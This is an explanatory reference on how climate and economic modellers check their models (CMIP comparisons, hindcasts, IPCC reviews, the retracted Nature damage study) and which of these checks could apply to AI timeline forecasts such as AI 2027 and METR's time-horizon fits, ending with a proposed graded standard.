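A global climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and calculates how heat, air and water move between the cells. Groups around the world build their own models and compare them through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). To join its sixth round, a group had to run a set of experiments with standard input data, document its model, and save the requested output, according to CMIP's guidance for modellers. The output is stored at centres around the world, but users can search it all at once.

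Eyring, Bony and colleagues set out the design in their *Overview of the CMIP6 experimental design and organization*. Every group simulates the climate from 1850 to near the present and runs a few idealised experiments. In one, carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, and in another it rises by 1% a year, so it doubles after 70 years. The warming at that point is the model's transient climate response.

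Suppose one climate model warms by 1.5 °C after 70 years and another by 2.5 °C. Both used the same carbon dioxide levels, so the difference must come from the models themselves. Researchers can then check the archived output to see whether clouds or ocean heat, for example, account for it. If each group had used its own emissions forecast, nobody could tell from the temperatures alone whether the groups disagreed about the climate or about future emissions.

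Climate models, like timeline models, can share mistakes because groups borrow code and methods from each other. Finding a shared mistake requires comparing their projections with what happened.

### Scoring fifty years of projections

*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observations.

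The other seven could have missed because the physics was wrong or because the modeller misjudged emissions. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog written by climate scientists, some old projections assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020. The actual figure was about 414. Even a model with perfect physics would have predicted too much warming from that input.

Hausfather and colleagues therefore scored the projections a second time, correcting for the inputs. They didn't need to rerun the old models. They divided each projection's warming by its increase in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so:

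implied transient climate response = 3.7 × warming / increase in forcing

In an invented example, a model projects 0.3 °C of warming per decade because its author expects forcing to rise by 0.6 watts per square metre per decade. Forcing actually rises by 0.4 watts, and the world warms by 0.2 °C. The projection was 50% too warm, but the model and the real climate both have an implied response of 1.85 °C, so the error came from the forcing forecast rather than the physics. A second model projects 0.2 °C from the same 0.6 watts. Its projected warming matches the observations, but its implied response is only about 1.2 °C. The modeller made two errors that cancelled out, which only the second score, the comparison of implied responses, can detect.

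On the second score, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known improvement was for James Hansen's 1988 NASA model. Its middle scenario had predicted roughly 50% too much warming, largely because it assumed too much methane and refrigerant gas.

The correction assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing, and past forcing is not known exactly. The check also covers only global average temperature, which is easier to predict than rainfall in one region. It was not fully independent, because Gavin Schmidt, one of the four authors, directed the NASA institute where Hansen had built the 1988 model. But Hausfather and colleagues released their data and their notebooks, which anyone can run in a web browser. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, included both comparisons in its Sixth Assessment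 under the title *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

### Models that warmed too fast

A good record for older models doesn't guarantee that newer ones are better. In CMIP's sixth round, several models projected that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 5 °C. The IPCC used other evidence as well, including past climates and the warming already observed, and judged the likely range to be 2.5 to 4 °C.

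The IPCC's experts kept the hot models in the archive but did not weight every model equally when assessing future global temperature. They combined the model results with other evidence, partly by using emulators. An emulator is a very simple climate model that researchers can adjust to reproduce a chosen climate sensitivity and run thousands of times. Kikstra, Nicholls and colleagues (2022), in *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways*, explain that emulators helped reconcile the experts' assessment with some of the raw model projections.

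This is a judgemental adjustment in the same sense as those in timeline models, but unlike most of those, it has a written justification based on several kinds of evidence. However, Georges Gehl complained in the IPCC's published review comments that the draft summary for policymakers gave no reason for the new approach, and that a non-expert could not tell whether the results had changed because of new knowledge or a different choice of method. Anyone who downloads the archive and averages all the models can still get more warming than the IPCC projects.

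### 78,007 comments

Gehl's complaint is public because the IPCC publishes every comment on its first two drafts, along with the authors' written reply. The review has three rounds, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). Experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Governments then comment on the final summary for policymakers before approving it line by line. Any expert can register as a reviewer, but reviewers must keep the drafts confidential until the final report is published.

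| Physical science report | Comments |
| --- | --- |
| First draft | 23,462 |
| Second draft | 51,387 |
| Final government review | 3,158 |
| Total | 78,007 |

The IPCC counts 234 authors, 1,891 individual reviewers and 47 governments for this report. It received about 78,000 review comments, or about 333 for each author and 31 for each of its roughly 2,500 pages. By comparison, GATE had two published reviews.

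Reviewers critique the draft's accuracy and completeness. The fact sheet does not mention rerunning code, and a report that draws on 14,000 publications could hardly require it. Reviewers may notice that a chapter relies too much on one paper, but they are unlikely to find a wrong number in that paper's data.

### Which emissions scenarios passed

The IPCC applied a more mechanical check to emissions scenarios, which describe how energy use, land use and pollution might develop. Modelling teams submitted 3,131 scenarios for the mitigation part of the Sixth Assessment. Of these, 2,266 were global and reported enough data to test, and the IPCC compared their starting values with recent history.

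| Test | Accepted range | Scenarios that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total carbon dioxide, 2019 | Within 40% of 44.3 billion tonnes | 23 |
| Carbon dioxide from energy and industry, 2019 | Within 20% of 37.6 billion tonnes | 55 |
| Methane, 2019 | Within 20% of 379 million tonnes | 139 |
| Change in energy and industry emissions, 2010–2020 | 0% to 50% growth | 74 |
| Carbon captured from energy, 2020 | 0 to 250 million tonnes | 77 |
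| Total energy supply, 2020 | Within 20% of 578 exajoules | 73 |
| Nuclear electricity, 2020 | Within 30% of 9.77 exajoules | 266 |
| Solar and wind electricity, 2020 | Within 50% of 8.51 exajoules | 377 |

In all, 580 scenarios failed at least one test and 1,686 passed. Some failed because they were old and assumed drastic global emissions cuts from 2015. Others had probably reported nuclear or renewable energy using a different accounting method. The IPCC sent each team its results so that the team could check for such errors.

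The ranges are wide, and Kikstra explains in a supplement that the writing team set them by expert judgement. A scenario also couldn't fail a test on a quantity it omitted, and 430 of the 2,266 scenarios gave no figure for solar and wind. Of the rest, one in five fell outside a range of half to one and a half times the real amount.

These tests cover only the starting point, so a scenario could match 2020 perfectly and still assume something absurd about 2040. The IPCC flagged some implausible later values, such as net negative carbon dioxide emissions before 2030, but did not exclude scenarios because of them.

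Of the scenarios that passed, 1,202 contained enough data for the IPCC to estimate their effect on temperature. The IPCC warns that its collection is not a statistical sample. One research project, ENGAGE, supplied 591 of the 1,202, so the number of scenarios that reach a given outcome depends partly on which project submitted the most.

The choice of emulator also affects how scenarios are classified. Kikstra and colleagues found that 97 scenarios kept warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot in the MAGICC emulator, and 203 did in the FaIR emulator. The two emulators projected similar temperatures, but many scenarios were so near the boundary that a small difference changed their category. The IPCC used MAGICC for the main classification because it projected slightly more warming, so a scenario that met a limit in MAGICC would generally meet it in the other emulators too.

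Outsiders can check all of this. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which hosts the database, numbers each release and asks users to cite the number. It published release 1.1 seven months after the first to make the report easier to reproduce, and it links to the code for the temperature calculations (IIASA, 2022). Modellers have since improved the vetting. The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) now publishes a scientific reason for each test, and its criteria classify a scenario with a missing figure as "insufficient reporting".

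### Pindyck's objection

Most of these scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which combine energy, economics and climate. GATE takes its label from these models. Some of them also estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the damage from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, attacked the models in a 2013 paper titled *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* and answered "Very little" at the start of its abstract.

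Pindyck argued that modellers choose the most important inputs more or less arbitrarily, and that putting these choices inside a complicated model makes them look like science. One such input is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. A trillion dollars of damage a hundred years from now counts as $138 billion today at a rate of 2% a year and $7.6 billion at 5%. Economists disagree about the rate partly for ethical reasons, so more climate data won't settle the disagreement.

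The damage function in a climate-economics model converts warming into lost output. Suppose a model assumes a 2% loss at 2.5 °C. If losses grow with the square of the warming, they reach 8% at 5 °C, and if they grow with the cube, 16%. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 5 °C of warming, so the data can't show which is right. Pindyck thought the models were of no use for assessing catastrophic outcomes, which might matter more than everything the models do cover.

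In 2017 the economists Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock argued for improving the models rather than abandoning them, because regulators have to weigh climate damage somehow and leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. John Weyant, who had organised many model comparisons, thought people should use them mainly for insight into how policies compare. Both points are reasonable, but neither gives a reader much help in deciding how far to trust a single dollar figure. Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly about the chance of very bad outcomes, which at least makes it obvious that the answer is a judgement.

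The US National Academies proposed a more practical remedy in their 2017 report *Valuing Climate Damages*. The government had been averaging the results of three models, each with its own treatment of climate and damages. The Academies recommended dividing the calculation into four modules, one covering population, growth and emissions and the others covering climate, damages and discounting. Specialists would document and update each module. Someone who distrusts the damage function could then replace it without changing the other modules.

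The US Environmental Protection Agency published estimates built this way in 2023. It estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 does $120 of damage with a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 with 2% and $340 with 1.5%. Using separate modules lets readers see how much the discount rate changes the estimate, though it doesn't settle Pindyck's complaint about that rate.

### One country's data

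Damage estimates based on past data should be less arbitrary. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, published *The economic commitment of climate change* in Nature. They compared economic growth with temperature and rainfall in an average of about 20 regions per country, and projected that climate change would lower world income by 19% within 26 years.

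People quickly used the result. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) repeated the result's range of 11% to 29%. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors based new estimates of climate damage on the result.

In August 2025 Nature published a critique by Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025), *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change*. They repeated the analysis they were criticising many times, leaving out one country each time. The Daily Herald reports that the result changed dramatically without Uzbekistan but barely changed when any other country was removed. In the data, Uzbekistan's economy collapsed by 90% in 2000 and rebounded about a decade later, according to EHN's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*, which summarises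 a Washington Post story.

Kotz's institute traced the error to the figures for 1995 to 1999. The source had adjusted incomes for differences in prices, but whoever prepared the figures converted them into local currency at the market exchange rate. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) says this caused the large jump between 1999 and 2000, when the data switched to another source. It does not mention the later rebound.

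| | Published in 2024 | Without Uzbekistan | Authors' revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income loss by about 2050 | 19% | 6% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | – | 6–31% |
| Loss by 2100, high emissions | 62% | 23% | – |
| Chance that damages differ between emissions scenarios by 2050 | 99% | – | 90% |

The estimates of 6% and 17% come from different changes to the analysis. Bearpark and colleagues removed Uzbekistan and kept the method the same. Kotz and colleagues corrected the bad figures, but they also removed growth rates that spanned two data sources and added a term to control for trends unrelated to climate. Correcting the figures should have much the same effect as deleting them, so the other changes probably pushed the estimate back up. The institute reports only the combined effect of the changes. It also says that removing Uzbekistan from the revised analysis gives a result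 within the main uncertainty range, but this is a weak check because that range runs from 6% to 31%.

### Twenty regions or one and a half

In *Matters Arising* (2025), Christof Schötz used Kotz and colleagues' public code and data and found a different problem. Kotz and colleagues had calculated their uncertainty as if regions of the same country provided independent evidence. But when one region's growth was higher than the model predicted, growth in the country's other regions usually was too, with an average correlation of 0.65.

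A standard formula shows how much this matters for a simple average:

effective number of regions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

Twenty regions with a correlation of 0.65 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent regions, so dividing a country into 20 parts gave the analysis 20 times as many rows but little more information. The exact effect on the paper's results is more complicated, because weather also varies between regions. When Schötz recalculated the uncertainty, the date by which damages under high and low emissions could be told apart moved from 2049 to after 2100, and the effect of average temperature on growth was no longer statistically significant.

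The revision by Kotz and colleagues allows for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart, because they found very little correlation at greater distances. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this did not resolve the issue, since regions in the same economy move together however far apart they are. Schötz's figures support this, with a correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country less than 1,000 km apart, 0.66 between those further apart, and only 0.17 between nearby regions in different countries. Most distant pairs are in different countries, so averaging all pairs together could make correlation seem to fade with distance. The revised model's extra controls might have reduced the correlation within countries, but someone would have to check whether they did.

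Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2025) retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 because, according to their *Retraction Note*, the changes were "too substantial for a correction". They thanked their critics by name and planned to submit a new version. The Potsdam Institute maintains in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) that the revised analysis still shows substantial damage that exceeds the cost of cutting emissions.

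The paper had passed peer review at one of the world's leading journals and was retracted nearly 20 months after publication. Its projected loss for 2100 was about three times as large as in similar studies, which was an earlier hint that something was wrong. Finding the cause required public data and one extra run for each country. One of the two published critiques came from a colleague, Schötz, who also works at the Potsdam Institute.

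Other research that uses the same data has begun to take the correction into account. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, a study of which countries get accurate forecasts, uses national income figures for Uzbekistan instead of the regional ones and cites the critique as the reason.

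## Which checking practices would carry over

Epidemic and climate modellers use at least seven kinds of check that AI forecasters could borrow. A fair way to choose between them is to ask which would have caught past mistakes, and five mistakes are documented clearly enough to use. Cotra and Davidson greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. The *AI 2027* model had an interpolation bug and ignored diminishing returns to research, and its best-known graph did not come from the model. METR's program for fitting time horizons applied a penalty (regularisation) that made its curves too shallow.

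The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains the interpolation bug in detail. AI was speeding up research by about 1.1x at the start of the simulation, and Lifland expected 8.5x from a superhuman coder. Lifland meant to interpolate the excess over 1, but the code interpolated the whole number. Halfway between the two points, that gives:

- as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06
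- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

When run backwards, the coded version gives past speed-ups below 1, as though early AI tools had slowed research down. Titotal had run this test, and the developers credit titotal with pointing out the bug, which their December 2025 post had mentioned without saying who found it. Fixing it moved the model's median date nine months later. The developers also addressed other points from titotal and from a second critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small improvements of their own. Together with the bug fix, these changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. This is the clearest case of outsiders changing a timeline model's date.

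### Seven practices against five mistakes

Each cell gives a judgement about whether the practice would have caught the mistake.

| Practice | Underestimated algorithmic progress | Interpolation bug | Missing diminishing returns | Regularisation mistake | Mismatched graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent code check | No: the code did what its authors meant | Perhaps: the write-up did not give the intended formula | Unlikely: titotal read the code and did not identify it | Perhaps: the penalty was in public code, but such penalties are common | Yes: the model's code would not reproduce the graph |
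| Reporting checklist | No: Cotra had already disclosed how little research she had done | Perhaps: if it made authors write out the formula | No: the authors did not know they were assuming this | Unlikely: disclosing a penalty does not show that it does harm | Probably: authors would have to say what produced each figure |
| Formal sensitivity analysis | Partly: it would flag the rate but give 3x a year little weight | Unlikely: it usually varies numbers, not formulas | No: there was no parameter to vary | Probably: if it varied the strength of the penalty | No: the graph was separate from the model |
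| Common-input comparison | No: every model would get the same wrong rate | Probably: other models would give lower speed-ups midway | Probably: Davidson's model already included them | Perhaps: but other fitting methods differ for legitimate reasons too | Perhaps: if someone compared the graph with archived output |
| Scored short-term forecasts | Probably: but only after several years | Perhaps: AI's effect on research is hard to measure | Unlikely: the effect is small at first | No: the same program would produce the scores | Perhaps: if the authors had registered a curve in advance |
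| Hindcast with corrected inputs | Partly: both authors knew their rate was below most measurements | Yes: the authors agree that it would have | No: the model passed without them | No: the penalty also distorts the past data | Probably: plotting the model's past would give a different curve |
| Published reviews with replies | Partly: a critic noticed, but nobody had to respond | Yes: titotal's critique led to it | Perhaps: with a reviewer who knew growth economics | Unlikely: reviewers seldom read code | Yes: titotal asked and Lifland confirmed it |

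The omission of diminishing returns would have been the hardest error to catch. After fixing the interpolation bug, the authors ran the old model backwards again and found that its superexponential version now fitted past time horizons well, though they attributed much of this to luck. The model still lacked diminishing returns, but AI had done so little research before 2025 that this barely affected the test. Comparing the *AI 2027* model with Davidson's would have worked better and required no new data. A permanent doubling of research output speeds up software progress forever in the *AI 2027* model but only temporarily in Davidson's, so one of them must be wrong.

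Running timeline models on common inputs would have hidden the underestimate of algorithmic progress. Modellers would therefore also have to score forecasts of the rate of algorithmic progress separately, as climate scientists do with forecasts of carbon dioxide levels.

One extra run with a much weaker penalty would have revealed the regularisation mistake. METR's program has a setting for how much the data count relative to the penalty, which METR has since raised from 10 to 100,000, making the penalty negligible. METR could also have simulated test results for a hypothetical AI with a 12-hour horizon and checked whether the program returned 12 hours.

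The mismatched graph also had a bug, which its authors found months after titotal's critique. They had meant to make each doubling of the time horizon 15% easier, but the code did this for each doubling of its *logarithm*, so the curve rose too fast in 2025.

Three of the five mistakes come from one famous model, and a practice can be tested only on mistakes that someone has found. The matrix therefore probably overstates how well published reviews and hindcasts catch mistakes, because a published critique that included a hindcast revealed some of these five.

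### What does not carry over

Epidemic forecasters can score a model every week, but a timeline model forecasts a milestone that happens once, and one outcome is little evidence of whether a 50% probability was reasonable. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits Moravec and others who extrapolated computing power with a "surprisingly good track record". But one of Moravec's dates has passed and the other is 14 years away, so that assessment is a judgement about which forecasts look sensible today.

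The milestones also change. The same post cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 under one definition of the milestone and 2116 under another. The AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder with Automated Coder, and later made its forecasts conditional on nobody slowing AI down. Definitions of time horizons differ too. METR sets no limit on speed or cost, whereas the AI Futures Project counts a task as done only if the AI is as fast as a typical human at the company and uses no more than its share of computing power. A checker would have to settle such differences before scoring anything.

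Combining COVID-19 forecasts helped partly because dozens of teams took part. Timeline modelling has a handful of teams, and they borrow parameters and staff from each other. To test its repaired interpolation, the AI Futures Project collected six estimates of how much past AI systems had sped up research. It sensibly did this before looking at the model's answer, but the estimates came from Lifland, Kokotajlo, their co-author Jurkovic and three scholars working with the project, so they can't count as six independent sources.

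Climate modellers put their output in a public archive, but AI companies own the most informative data on AI-assisted research. METR could publish only part of what Anthropic showed it.

Hindcasts are weaker too, because AI has been automating research for only a short time. According to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models fit METR's data about equally well but disagree strongly about the future, so a hindcast can rule out an absurd model but can't show which of those four is right.

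### Grading the predictions that come due first

A modeller can still make predictions about the years before the milestone and score those. *AI 2027* contained many such predictions. For each measurable one, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, where 1x means on schedule and 0.5x means half as fast.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
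| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The graders first estimated the overall pace at about 65% in early 2026, and by August they put it at 70% to 90%. This is probably the best attempt so far to score a timeline forecast before its milestone, but the percentage depends heavily on choices the graders made afterwards.

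Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so the average is higher if the predictions are not grouped by category. The result also depends on which curve is chosen as the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published graph with the bug.

The baselines also changed. AI Futures Project now thinks its starting estimate of uplift in *AI 2027* was too high. *AI 2027* came out before METR published its first trial of AI coding tools, in which developers worked more slowly with AI. AI Futures Project's uplift estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so the grading shows hardly any progress, although the organization believes there was a lot.

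The 65% and 70–90% figures aren't directly comparable because the AI Futures Project dropped older predictions in August, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and presumably the SWE-bench miss among them. Its worst miss was on public concern about AI. The survey it had chosen showed no change, and it wondered whether a different measure would have been better. That may be right, but any forecaster could say the same after a miss.

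*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's assessment from around October 2025, put progress only about a month behind the scenario. Six months after publication, that is a pace of roughly 83%, well above the authors' own first figure, so the comparison doesn't suggest that they graded themselves generously. Their grading was also a useful guide to the direction of later revisions. It implied a date for Automated Coder about a year before Kokotajlo's model-based date at the time, and his November revision moved earlier too.

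Short-term forecasts can also be scored without a scenario. Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been too low. Such quick feedback is encouraging, but METR's measurements are so uncertain that even a forecast with a clear deadline can be hard to score.

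Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for 2025. Forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two, so anyone who checked only one of these forecasts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Committing before seeing the answer

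Modellers can set their parameters before seeing the resulting date. Lifland tried this with the parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Without knowing what the answers would imply, Lifland estimated how hard it would be to improve from one-hour to four-hour tasks, from one-week to four-week tasks, and from one-year to four-year tasks. Comparing hours with weeks implied a value of 0.93, and comparing weeks with years implied 0.7.

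To see how much this matters, take a first doubling of 5.5 months and ignore any speed-up from AI. The time horizon then becomes infinite after:

5.5 / (1 − *d*) months

This gives 79 months if *d* is 0.93 and 18 months if it is 0.7. Lifland settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted the past badly and looked too aggressive next to other trends. Lifland chose between the blind estimates after looking at results, so they did not decide the value. But Lifland published both, so an outsider can see the alternative, which a finished parameter file leaves out.

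Forecasters and those who grade their forecasts can also say beforehand what evidence would change their minds. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and twofold or less for later ones. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

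### What checks cost and who would pay

Rerunning someone's code is cheap. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) cite an average cost of $365 per study at ten leading economics journals and about $750 per article at the American Economic Association. At those prices, trying to reproduce all nine timeline models would cost between $3,300 and $6,750.

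AI should further reduce the effort of checking. In 2024 Brodeur and colleagues assigned 288 researchers at random to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a published social science paper. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the rest had to let ChatGPT direct the work and could not read the paper or code themselves.

| | People only | People assisted by ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
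| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The 37% figure is far out of date because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could handle tasks that take a person a few minutes. The best models of late 2026 can finish tasks that take a person about a week. The drop in major errors found, from 1.70 to 0.74, may remain relevant as a warning for longer, because it concerns how people work when they have help. The assisted teams may have read the code less closely, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. It makes sense to have AI re-run every new version of a timeline model. But to find an error like the interpolation bug, a human or AI checker needs to know what the author intended, and the write-up of *AI 2027* did not include that information.

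Close reading takes more work, and so far volunteers have done most of it. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under its bounty programme. This was excellent value for the project, since the corrections moved its forecast date by more than two years, but poor pay for the work. Titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* covered only the timelines forecast because the whole project was so large. Bounties also let a model's authors decide what counts as a mistake, and they are unlikely to attract reviewers to little-known models.

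The UK Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025) requires some independent checking of every analysis, and more when the risk is higher. Risk factors include how new and complex the method is, how much a decision depends on the analysis, and how much it could affect the public. By that standard, a colleague with a calculator could check the one-line uplift model, but the AI Futures Model needs an outside audit because it is new and complex and its authors have used its forecasts to argue for a pause in AI development.

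The guidance also recommends an assumptions log, which records each assumption, its effect and reliability, and who made it, when and why. The log would include Kokotajlo's decision to shorten the time horizon required for Automated Coder because a new AI model was impressive. For repeated runs of the same analysis, the guidance advises focusing on version control and on each run's data and parameters, which suits timeline models that change every few months.

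In government, a commissioner asks for the analysis and decides how much checking it needs. Most timeline models have no commissioner because their authors publish on their own initiative, and the people who rely on the predicted dates pay nothing. Funders are the obvious candidates to pay for routine checks. They could set aside a small part of each grant for a reviewer whom the authors don't choose. If a government wanted to base a costly policy on a model, it should pay for the audit.

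### Whether standards would deter publication

The AI Futures Project argues that it would be a shame if the amount a good model has to include deterred people from publishing forecasts. It gives the example of Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, who published an estimate of how much computation transformative AI would need to run. Because Sanders published without waiting for a formal audit, Kokotajlo could say in the comments that he thought the estimate was many orders of magnitude too high, and they had a productive exchange.

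This is a good argument against requiring an audit before publication, but a weaker one against requirements that take little time. Lifland had planned to replace the mismatched graph but ran out of time before the deadline. Marking the curve as a sketch would have taken a minute. The heavier checks can come later, once people start using a model to justify decisions. Some people would still be deterred, especially those who build models in their spare time, and nobody seems to have measured how large this effect would be.

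### A graded minimum standard

The standard below is this reference's own proposal. Each level includes the ones above it.

| Level | Which models | What the authors provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Any model with a published date | The exact code and parameters behind the date, with a version number; a source for each parameter, or the word "judgement"; figures drawn by the code or marked as sketches; the model's output next to the forecaster's adjusted date |
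| 2 | Models that their authors use to argue for a policy | A run over past years; sensitivity tests that vary formulas and settings as well as parameters; a dated record of parameters chosen before seeing results; several predictions due within a year, with a scoring rule |
| 3 | Models that a government or large funder relies on for a costly decision | A paid code audit by someone the authors did not choose; published reviews with a reply to every point; a comparison with another model on identical inputs; access for an auditor to any private data |

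Level 1 would have exposed the mismatched graph. Level 2 would have caught the interpolation bug and probably the regularisation mistake. Its scored predictions would also eventually have shown that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra and Davidson assumed. The omission of diminishing returns would probably have gone unnoticed until the comparison at level 3.

The AI Futures Model currently belongs at level 2. For it to meet level 1, its developers would need to release the code and the parameter file for each dated update. They already publish the model's output separately from their own forecasts.

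The authors have already done much of what level 2 requires. The simulation starts in 2012, so they would only have to publish a comparison of its early years with measurements. Kwa has tested some of the parameters and built a simpler version of the model. The authors say they tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, and a dated file would let others confirm this. The model calculates coding uplift for every year, so registering a few of those values as predictions would take little extra effort.

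If a government based a pause on the forecast, the model would need to meet level 3. Davidson's and Kwa's models could serve for the comparison, and a funder could hire the auditor. But the auditor would also have to see the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report, which would require Anthropic's permission.
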